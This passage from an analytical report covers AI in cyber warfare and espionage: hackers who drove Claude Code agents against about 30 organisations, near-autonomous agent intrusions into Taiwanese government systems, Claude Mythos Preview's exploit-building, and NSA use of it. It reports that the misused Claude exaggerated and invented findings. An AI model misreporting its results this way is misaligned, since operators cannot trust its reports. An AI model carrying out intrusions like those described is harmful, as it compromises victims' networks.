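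The claim that Iran could not respond effectively was also too strong. If cyber operations blinded Iran, they did so only partly or briefly. At the same briefing, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth described Iranian missiles and drones falling on neighbouring countries and said that four Americans had died. The Department of War Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that by 30 June Iran and its allies had killed seven American service members and wounded 417. Iranian strikes also caused about $184 million of damage to American diplomatic buildings in four countries. *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'* (Novelly, 2026) reports that General Whiting, a senior US commander, acknowledged that Iran had hit important radars.

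The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day is a better example of what prepared access can do. Hurel's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, published by RUSI, reconstructs the operation from press reports. A CIA source revealed where Khamenei would be, and the two governments changed the timing of the whole attack to catch him there. Israel already had access to traffic and security cameras in Tehran, which helped it follow Iranian leaders' movements. Someone then disrupted the mobile phone towers near his compound so that his bodyguards would not receive a warning. The disruption needed to last only until the bombs fell, and the hacking helped mostly through what the Israelis had learned beforehand.

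Even this success did not settle the war. The two sides agreed a ceasefire on 7 April and signed a memorandum in June, but fighting continued. In July, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) said that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. The war was still going on in November.

Iranian hacking also continued after Israel claimed in early March to have bombed the headquarters of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber forces. The Soufan Center (2026) judged that the strikes had weakened some of Iran's most skilled hacking groups, while its proxies kept operating. In July, attacks on American water utilities targeted control equipment at more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Investigators suspected groups linked to Iran but had not proved it by late August (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking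 campaign*). *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) attributes the attacks to Iran and considers them months in the making. In early December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported that one group had returned with greater capabilities.

These attacks let Iran strike towns that its missiles could not reach. They frightened people and embarrassed the government, but there is no public sign that they changed American policy.

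### Why cyber attack is a weak weapon on its own

Most of the disruption from cyber operations in Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran lasted hours or days. The operations that helped an army most, such as the one against Tehran's phone towers, were timed to fit a physical attack. Much also depended on the defender. Ukraine recovered quickly because it had prepared, while Venezuela had neglected its grid for years. NotPetya did the most economic damage but had almost no military value, because nobody could direct it or time it to help troops.

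Sceptics conclude that cyber attack is useful for supporting an army but weak by itself, partly because its results are uncertain. A commander who bombs a substation can photograph the damage, whereas hackers may lose their access the day before an attack, or succeed without being able to prove it. Bahrami and colleagues quote a 2017 warning from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, that nobody can put cyber weapons in storage and be confident they will work when needed. Spies and saboteurs can tolerate that uncertainty. Stuxnet's operators did not need to break any particular centrifuge on any particular day, but soldiers crossing a border need the enemy's radar to fail at a set time.

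An army must also be able to strike again, which is hard when each attack shows the defender how the attacker got in. The Atlantic Council notes that attacks like Stuxnet take years to prepare. NotPetya also fits the trade-off Maschmeyer describes between speed, intensity and control, since it gained intensity but lost control.

Cyber attacks alone have not forced a government to give way either. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Cyber Wars That Weren't* compares Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and an earlier conflict between Israel and Iran. Attackers included cyber operations in their opening plans but achieved only tactical disruption. An essay in Lawfare concedes that cyber coercion is notoriously difficult, but argues that Washington should try it on Venezuela, with small and precise demands, because it might be more humane and effective than further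 military attacks. In December 2025, Venezuela's state oil company suffered a cyber attack that reportedly interrupted deliveries, and it blamed the United States. No independent investigator has confirmed this, and Maduro stayed in power until soldiers removed him.

The sceptics' case is strongest for cyber operations meant to disrupt and weakest for those that gather intelligence, because when hacking helps an air force find a target, the record shows only an accurate strike. Secrecy also distorts the evidence, since governments rarely publish their failures and may hide their best successes so they can reuse the methods.

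### Would a war with China be different?

Russia was much stronger than Ukraine on paper, and the United States was far stronger than Venezuela or Iran. Bahrami and colleagues observe that cyber attacks have mattered on the battlefield only when the attacker was vastly superior, as Russia was in Georgia in 2008, and had little effect when the two sides were closer in strength. That suggests they would achieve less in a war between great powers such as the United States and China, where both sides have skilled defenders.

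Bombs usually work better than cyber attacks, but cyber attacks may matter more against targets that a government cannot or dares not bomb. Russia could bomb Ukrainian substations, so it had little need to hack them. China could not bomb a port in California without risking nuclear war, so a cyber attack using footholds like Volt Typhoon's might be its only acceptable way to delay ships there. Similarly, Iran's hackers could reach Minnesota, which was beyond the range of its missiles. The Soufan Center expects China to study the American operations in Iran as a model for a war over Taiwan.

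AI could weaken the sceptics' other argument, that human labour limits cyber operations. According to Just Security, Russia's hackers struggled after the first weeks of the invasion because they had too few skilled operators to plan and adapt new attacks. AI agents might do that work in many networks at once. The article describes a future class of agent that could run an entire campaign that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months. AI has already done most of the work in some intrusions, though these were for espionage.

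Bahrami and colleagues compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If hackers can disable the controls of ten substations a day and engineers can restore six, 28 substations are out of action after a week, even though every failure is temporary. If the engineers can restore ten or more, the damage never builds up. Until now, human hackers have usually been too slow to stay ahead of repairs. Bahrami and colleagues argue that with AI, attackers could keep finding new flaws and targets faster than the victim can recover, making the damage effectively permanent.

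The argument is plausible, but it has gaps. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers switched to manual control, and with the network disconnected, no number of AI agents could have reopened the breakers they were operating by hand. Faster attackers would still have to get into isolated networks and understand unfamiliar equipment, and their increased activity would give defenders more chances to detect them. Defenders can also use AI to find intruders and repair software. The paper treats the Caracas blackout as an established cyber attack, which the evidence does not justify. Two of its five writers work for Dreadnode, a company that develops offensive AI. The risk is greatest where utilities have automated their equipment and no longer employ enough people to run it by hand.

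American commanders are already acting on the belief that AI will make a difference. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks and that the military urgently needed the same tools (*To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). Rudd reported more than 8,000 cyber missions in 2025, a quarter more than the year before. He added in his written statement that many of Cyber Command's AI pilot projects were already affecting operations, and that the advantage would go to whichever side could build, deploy and update its models faster. Both were asking Congress for support and gave no examples that outsiders could check.

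## Espionage run by AI agents: the campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Commanders expect AI to speed up their hacking in wartime, but the best-documented cases so far come from espionage. From late 2025, companies and governments described break-ins in which AI agents did much of the technical work. The two that drew the most attention were a campaign against about 30 organisations that ran on an American model and an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems.

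### Claude and the 30 targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, detected hackers using its service to break into other organisations. It investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it found, and alerted victims and the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The targets were roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

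The hackers had built a control program around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands on a computer. A person entered a target, and the program passed tasks to several copies of Claude. These mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and searched databases. The program recorded what each copy found, so an operation could run for days without anyone having to reconstruct its progress. Claude also wrote up each stage. Anthropic saw signs that the hackers had handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

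Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People made the main decisions: which targets to attack, whether to move from studying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

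Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful break-ins, though it said the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made things up. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

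Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont of Britain, complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its account. Reports of this kind normally list indicators of compromise, such as the server addresses and file fingerprints an intruder used, so that other organisations can search their networks for them. Anthropic listed none, named no victims and did not explain how it knew that the Chinese state was involved. It also first claimed that the hackers had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, at a rate of several per second.

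Anthropic had some excuse, since victims often insist on confidentiality and these hackers relied mostly on free security-testing tools, which leave few distinctive traces. The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent has a different weakness. Anthropic could see only what passed through its own service, so if the hackers did other work by hand or with another model, Claude's real share was lower.

Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) recalled that experts had predicted fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away. This campaign was not fully autonomous, because people approved every important step. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) concludes that it looked like an experiment to see what AI could do for China's Ministry of State Security, and was "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful". That assessment fits the published evidence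 better than Anthropic's description of a fundamental shift.

### The intrusion into Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026 Dream, an Israeli company that sells cyber defences to governments, described an operation that appeared to need less supervision. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream had found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the hackers' system. Dream used them to reconstruct four days in July, when up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents then scanned for weaknesses in the government's IT suppliers, an email system, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream did not report any disruption.

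When an approach failed, the agents searched published security research and public databases of software flaws for techniques that suited their target, then tried again. Amir Becker, Dream's strategy chief, compared this to the way a human team works. But Dream also wrote that building such a system requires careful human adjustment. Cris Thomas, an outside security researcher, said in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) that a capable operator had chosen whom to attack and set the objective. The term "near-autonomous", which Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, used in SC Media, is therefore more accurate than the "fully autonomous" of some headlines.

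Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed part of this account the next day. It said hackers from overseas had attacked government agencies in July, combining manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw, and that it had begun issuing warnings on 20 July. The ministry's monthly cybersecurity bulletin, *資通安全網路月報* (2026), adds that the hackers broke into a cloud service, causing a data leak, and exploited existing flaws in individual websites. The ministry did not confirm Dream's figures for accounts and records.

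The ministry said it had determined the source of the attacks, but Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) notes that it did not disclose that source. Dream blamed no particular group and at first would not name the victim, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan.

The public evidence for a Chinese link is mostly linguistic. According to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, the operators wrote their messages in the simplified characters used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. This makes a Chinese operator likely, especially given the target, but it does not show whether that operator was a state agency, a contractor or a criminal. A careful intruder could also have planted the messages. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters,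 so outsiders cannot examine the archive for stronger evidence.

Nobody has publicly identified the model. OpenClaw and Hermes, the two programs the hackers used, are open-source frameworks that give a model tools and coordinate its work. Both can run with many different models. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had used open-source models, but *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Dream could not determine which model they had used. The case is therefore good evidence of what agents can do, but not of what Chinese models in particular can do.

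### Chinese groups and open-weight models

Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malicious software, according to TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks hackers. Bloomberg reported the findings on 24 August in *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The groups used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and other open-weight models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, but said hackers in China liked DeepSeek's because they perform well and are easy to adapt.

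The finding is important but hard to interpret. More attacks need not mean more successful ones, and the groups might have grown busier for other reasons, such as new orders or more staff. Taiwan's own statistics show no comparable jump. Its government agencies reported 145 security incidents in July 2026, including 62 from exercises, which was 38 per cent fewer than a year earlier. But agencies can report only what they notice, and TeamT5 counted attacks by particular groups, which were not necessarily aimed at Taiwan's government.

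Hackers also mix models. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong in June. Their logs showed Chinese hackers using Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to rework attack code and create deceptive web pages. The hackers' targets included government bodies in Thailand and Afghanistan, Taiwanese companies, and financial firms on three continents. In July, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker was using DeepSeek's models to run attacks on Asian organisations.

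Experienced hackers found DeepSeek's models useful even though the models were well behind the best American ones. This weakens the idea that espionage forces governments to race for the most capable model. For routine break-ins, a good, inexpensive model whose use no outside company oversees may suit a spy agency better than the leading one.

### QScan and the limits of automation without agents

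China could search the internet for targets on a huge scale without AI agents. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind QScan and QTRouter, platforms that Chinese hackers had used against NASA and the Federal Reserve. QTFY, a group employed by a private company in Nanjing, built them. Its customers included the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it had been active since May 2018.

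QScan divided its scanning among many computers, mostly rented outside China. A central server handed out the tasks, and another server collected the results. The scanner looked for weaknesses in the networks of chosen victims. It also found and infected cameras, routers and similar devices, which QTRouter then used to disguise where the hackers' traffic came from. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes a database of nearly a decade of scans. When someone discovered a new software flaw, QTFY could use the database to look up who was exposed without scanning the internet again.

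QScan was automated, but it only repeated checks that its engineers had written. It could produce a list of a thousand vulnerable servers, but people then had to decide which mattered, adapt an attack to each one, explore the servers they broke into and read what they stole. AI agents took over these tasks in the two campaigns. An agency that already has such a list stands to gain the most from AI agents, because it no longer needs a skilled hacker for every server.

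QScan's programmers had written the domain names into the software, so both platforms stopped working when the FBI seized the domains. Agents need not have this weakness, because a group that assembles them from free software on rented servers can move them elsewhere in hours. But the group would still need something like QTRouter to hide its traffic, and this equipment can be seized too. Uren expects China to rebuild in any case, because a sister network of the one Volt Typhoon used has more than doubled in size since the FBI's operation in 2023.

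### What agents change for a spy agency

Agents mainly save the labour of skilled hackers, who are scarce even in large countries, as Russia found within weeks of invading Ukraine. If an operator spends ten minutes approving work that takes an agent an hour, one person could in theory run six break-ins at once. If the work takes four hours and approval still takes ten minutes, the number rises to 24. The actual number in 2025 must have been lower, because someone had to check Claude's output for false claims, but the models have improved since.

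AI agents also save labor after the theft. Spy agencies can steal far more than their analysts can read, and in the 2025 campaign Claude sorted stolen files by likely intelligence value and wrote summaries. An agency with few operators and analysts has to reserve them for important victims. AI agents make it worthwhile to target a minor ministry or a supplier of office software as well, even if most attempts fail.

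Agents also work faster. Volt Typhoon's hackers took nine months to cross the network of one water utility, whereas the agents in Taiwan needed four days to take over 85 accounts. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because Volt Typhoon wanted to stay hidden for years and had no reason to hurry. Speed can also give an intruder away, since no employee sends several requests a second. It helps most in theft, where the intruder can copy the files and leave before the defenders react, and least in pre-positioning.

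People still decide which country to spy on and what the stolen information means. The Taiwanese bulletin describes common website flaws that the owners could have repaired, and Anthropic found little advanced attack code in the 2025 campaign. Claude Mythos Preview went further in 2026 by finding serious flaws that nobody knew about. Neither campaign shows that agents can reach a network with no outside connection or operate unfamiliar machinery. The agents in both campaigns followed human orders, unlike those that broke into outside companies' systems during security tests in the summer of 2026.

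Trend Micro's account of an attack in Mexico suggests that great powers will not be the only ones to benefit from AI agents. A hacker group that Trend Micro calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 compromised six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026, with an AI agent helping from first entry onwards. States with large hacking forces may gain more in absolute terms, but smaller states gain abilities they could not otherwise have had.

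### When no company can see the misuse

Anthropic found the 2025 campaign because every request to Claude passed through the company's computers. It could read the hackers' instructions, connect accounts that behaved alike, see which organisations were under attack and shut the hackers out. It has continued to publish its findings, including a September 2026 misuse report that covered more than 30 groups.

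When a hacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private server, the developer receives no data about how it is used. The developer has no account to ban and no records to give investigators, and it cannot recall the copy. The same would be true of an American or European open-weight model. DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, where it could in principle watch for abuse as Anthropic does. But Lee points out that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse of their products.

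Investigators then have to rely on victims noticing an intrusion or on hackers making mistakes. Dream had the hackers' archive and Hunt.io had their servers, but these were lucky finds, and a more careful group would leave less behind.

AI agents also make attribution harder. Analysts usually group intrusions by shared code, servers and habits before they try to link the group to a government. The choice of model is weak evidence, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. If many groups use the same free agent software, their intrusions will look alike. Agents also lack the working hours and typing mistakes that can help identify human operators.

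AI can also make one group look like several. The security company Bitdefender attributed seven remote-control programs to a single group, SilkParasite, which spied on Central Asian governments. Two of the programs had the same overall design but were written in different programming languages and communicated in different ways. Bitdefender suspected that the group had given the same plan to an AI tool twice, though it conceded that the similarity was not conclusive. It linked SilkParasite to China with only medium confidence. Uren warns that grouping intrusions this way is about to get much harder, and that groups that can write new tools quickly will recover sooner after someone exposes their old ones.

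However, agents keep detailed notes of their work so that they or their operators can resume it. Investigators who obtain these notes, as Dream did, may learn more about an operation's aims and methods than they would from malware. Governments also have sources of evidence that do not depend on the hacker's tools, including informants, intercepted messages and payment records. The FBI traced QTFY to a named company with named customers. An agency that uses AI agents must still rent servers, pay contractors and deliver the stolen files to someone.

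Attribution will therefore probably become slower and less certain, though not impossible, and this would weaken deterrence. If a victim's chance of identifying the culprit fell from 40 to 20 per cent, the same penalty would deter half as much. The victim would also have twice as many attacks to investigate if TeamT5's figure held more widely.

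## Claude Mythos Preview and its use by American agencies

The AI agents in the espionage campaigns of 2025 and 2026 mostly exploited known software flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find new flaws and write the code to exploit them. The company withheld it from the public but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before equally capable models became common. The NSA reportedly also got access, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security.

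### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break in through a zero-day vulnerability, an attacker must find the flaw and then build an exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw to gain access. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws that the developers of the web browser Firefox had already repaired. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a second test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully updated programs, while Opus 4.6 took complete control of none.

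To search for new flaws, the researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model little more than a short written request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and reported any it found with a working demonstration. For large programs, it first ranked each file by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies then worked on different files, starting with the highest-ranked, and a final copy discarded trivial findings.

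In this way the model found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that another computer has confirmed receiving, but it did not check where a confirmed range began. The numbers that count the data eventually wrap around to zero, so an attacker could choose a starting number that seemed to lie both before a gap and after everything confirmed so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

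Some of the flaws would be of little use to a spy. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it. The model also found a flaw in software that cloud providers use to keep their customers separate, but could not build a working exploit for it. It did write an exploit that gave an outsider full control of a server running FreeBSD, another operating system. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones by the morning.

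Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. A company that improves a programming assistant for its customers may therefore also make it better at hacking, whether or not any government wants this. This weakens the claim that cyber competition drives AI development, although it gives governments a strong reason to care who leads in AI.

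In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in building exploits. These judgements are compatible because finding flaws and building exploits are different tasks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic restricted the model largely because it could combine several flaws into a complete attack.

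### Repairs fall behind

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

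Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. According to the company's figures, few of the flaws had been repaired by that date.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
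| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Some of the 530 flaws went to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. The company's totals for the same day, quoted in Openwall (2026), show 1,596 flaws of all severities reported in 281 projects and 97 repaired.

Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the low number of repairs. Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies working on their own code went faster, and users of Anthropic's security tool repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a model already on public sale.

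Schneier also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. The company could not describe unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, so Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of some of their reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had the report in April. A government could use the same method to show that it had held a secret cyber weapon, but not to threaten anyone with it, because nobody can check the hash until the government reveals the weapon.

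### From Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures their progress partly by having them attack simulated company networks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute had deliberately built the network with a way in, and nobody was defending it.

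For its next test, the AI Security Institute spent five months building a network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results, published on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

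The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A government agency might not face the safeguards that apply to the public if it could obtain a version without them or train its own model. The lack of defenders is the bigger limitation for judging espionage, because the models did not have to avoid detection.

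Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could do reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, before Mythos Preview, the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, its highest level. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model qualifies if it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

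### The Pentagon's ban and the NSA's access

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the department sought contract terms allowing it to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to stop doing business with the company and labelled it a "supply chain risk". CPO Magazine notes that the ban also applied to contractors on military work. Anthropic sued the government.

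In April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, did not have it. Each report cites two unnamed people. If both reports were right, Anthropic had given the model to the NSA, which attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, but not to CISA, whose role is purely defensive.

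The reports of offensive use also come from unnamed people. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* says the Financial Times reported in June that the NSA was using the model "for offensive cyber operations" with the help of about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that the NSA could use it against networks in China or Iran, but that it was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* gives a weaker version of the same report, saying the agency had only "begun exploring" offensive uses after searching its own systems and Microsoft's for flaws.

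These articles all repeat one newspaper's account, so they do not corroborate each other. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, citing current and former officials, that tests were under way to see whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. Together, the reports make it likely that the NSA was at least testing Mythos Preview for use in attacks. Nobody has named a foreign network that the agency entered with it.

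Cyber Command has been more open. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Axios in *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* that he was building systems that could swap one company's model for another's, even "an open-source made-in-China model" if his operators wanted it. The command got its first dedicated AI budget in 2026. Novotny ruled out using the tools without human oversight, but he also described training a model "to go hack an entire country" while keeping it away from hospitals and schools. This suggests that the command wants AI to do far more than help individual hackers.

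Cyber Command and the NSA have also set up a joint task force to bring commercial AI models onto their top-secret networks. Politico learned of it from three unnamed people and an internal email. Charles Moore, a retired general and former deputy head of the command, told Politico that the task force was necessary, according to The Decoder. A June 2026 executive order covers classified evaluations of AI models' cyber abilities. American officials could learn from the secret results what a new model can do, but foreign governments would have to guess, as they already do with other cyber capabilities.

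Some commanders see less need for the newest models. DefenseScoop reports that one military cyber commander, Eubank, has his staff train their own AI agents and has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable ones available. Switching between suppliers also makes the military less dependent on any one company, including Anthropic. Still, the NSA kept using Anthropic's model even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had banned the company. Senior NSA officials argued that without the model, finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This is good evidence that cyber competition increases government demand for the best models, for defence as well as attack.

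When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it wrote that the new cyber capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". This argument serves the company's commercial interests, but officials who worry about Chinese hackers have reason to find it persuasive.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Anyone who finds a software flaw can report it so the developer can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break in. How far AI shifts the balance between offence and defence depends on who finds flaws first and how quickly fixes reach vulnerable networks.

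Installing a repair is often the slowest step. A repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and Mythos Preview proved able to turn known flaws into exploits. If skilled hackers once needed three weeks to do this and a model needs one day, a company that installs repairs within a week would go from being safe from such attacks to being exposed for six days. A utility that waits six months would go from about 159 days of exposure to about 179. AI therefore makes the biggest difference to organisations that used to install repairs quickly enough, because careless ones, such as the utility in Littleton that Volt Typhoon entered, were already in danger.

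The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it for its own hackers. EternalBlue, the NSA tool that spread NotPetya, is the best-known example of the harm that keeping one can do. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's RAND Corporation study of a private collection of zero-day exploits, estimated that outsiders found only about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given year. At that rate, a government can keep a flaw for years with little risk that a rival will find it. If many states search the same software with similar AI models, they will find more of the same flaws. Each secret will then lose its value sooner, and keeping it will put a government's own networks in more danger.

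The exception is a state with a clearly better model, because it can find flaws that its rivals cannot and has less to fear from keeping them secret. A lead in AI could therefore tempt a government to report fewer flaws. The advantage might be brief, since Anthropic expected others to have similar models within six to 24 months of April 2026. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which had trailed the leading ones by six to ten months in 2025, had since narrowed the gap on cyber tasks. It cautioned that they might not match more recent leaps as quickly.

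Andrew Lohn's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists asymmetries between attackers and defenders that AI might change, under five headings: changes to the digital environment, the hardening of systems, the tactics of an intrusion, incentives and opportunities, and strategic effects in crises and wars. Developments under different headings can favour different sides. Mythos Preview helps the companies that harden software, while the agents that entered Taiwanese networks helped intruders once they were inside. Caleb Withers warned in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, that new AI capabilities could shift the overall balance towards attackers.

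Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has given a practical reason to share that fear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) quotes his conclusion that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, so it can keep trying without supervision. A defender's AI often has no clear sign that it has made a network safer, and a bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so people have to approve its actions.

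Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to benefit at first and defenders later. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers to some extent, as people had feared, but developers now use them routinely to make software safer. AI could eventually let developers remove most flaws before they release a program, an opportunity attackers do not have. The comparison is reasonable for new software from well-funded companies, but less reassuring for older systems such as a pump controller that nobody has updated in fifteen years.

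On 22 June 2026 the leaders of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI would transform both cyber attack and defence. They wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They advised organisations to install security updates faster, replace old systems and disconnect equipment that does not need to be online.

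The expected wave of attacks was slow to arrive. By late September software makers had issued repairs at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still true in early November, when the developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had just repaired more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The hackers combined free attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They used only familiar weaknesses, and their activity was easy to detect.

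So far, AI has helped attackers mainly by making ordinary hacking easier, and ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly all of these attacks. The figures are weak evidence about the most skilled states, because a spy agency that used new flaws carefully would try to avoid detection, and its victims might not notice for years.

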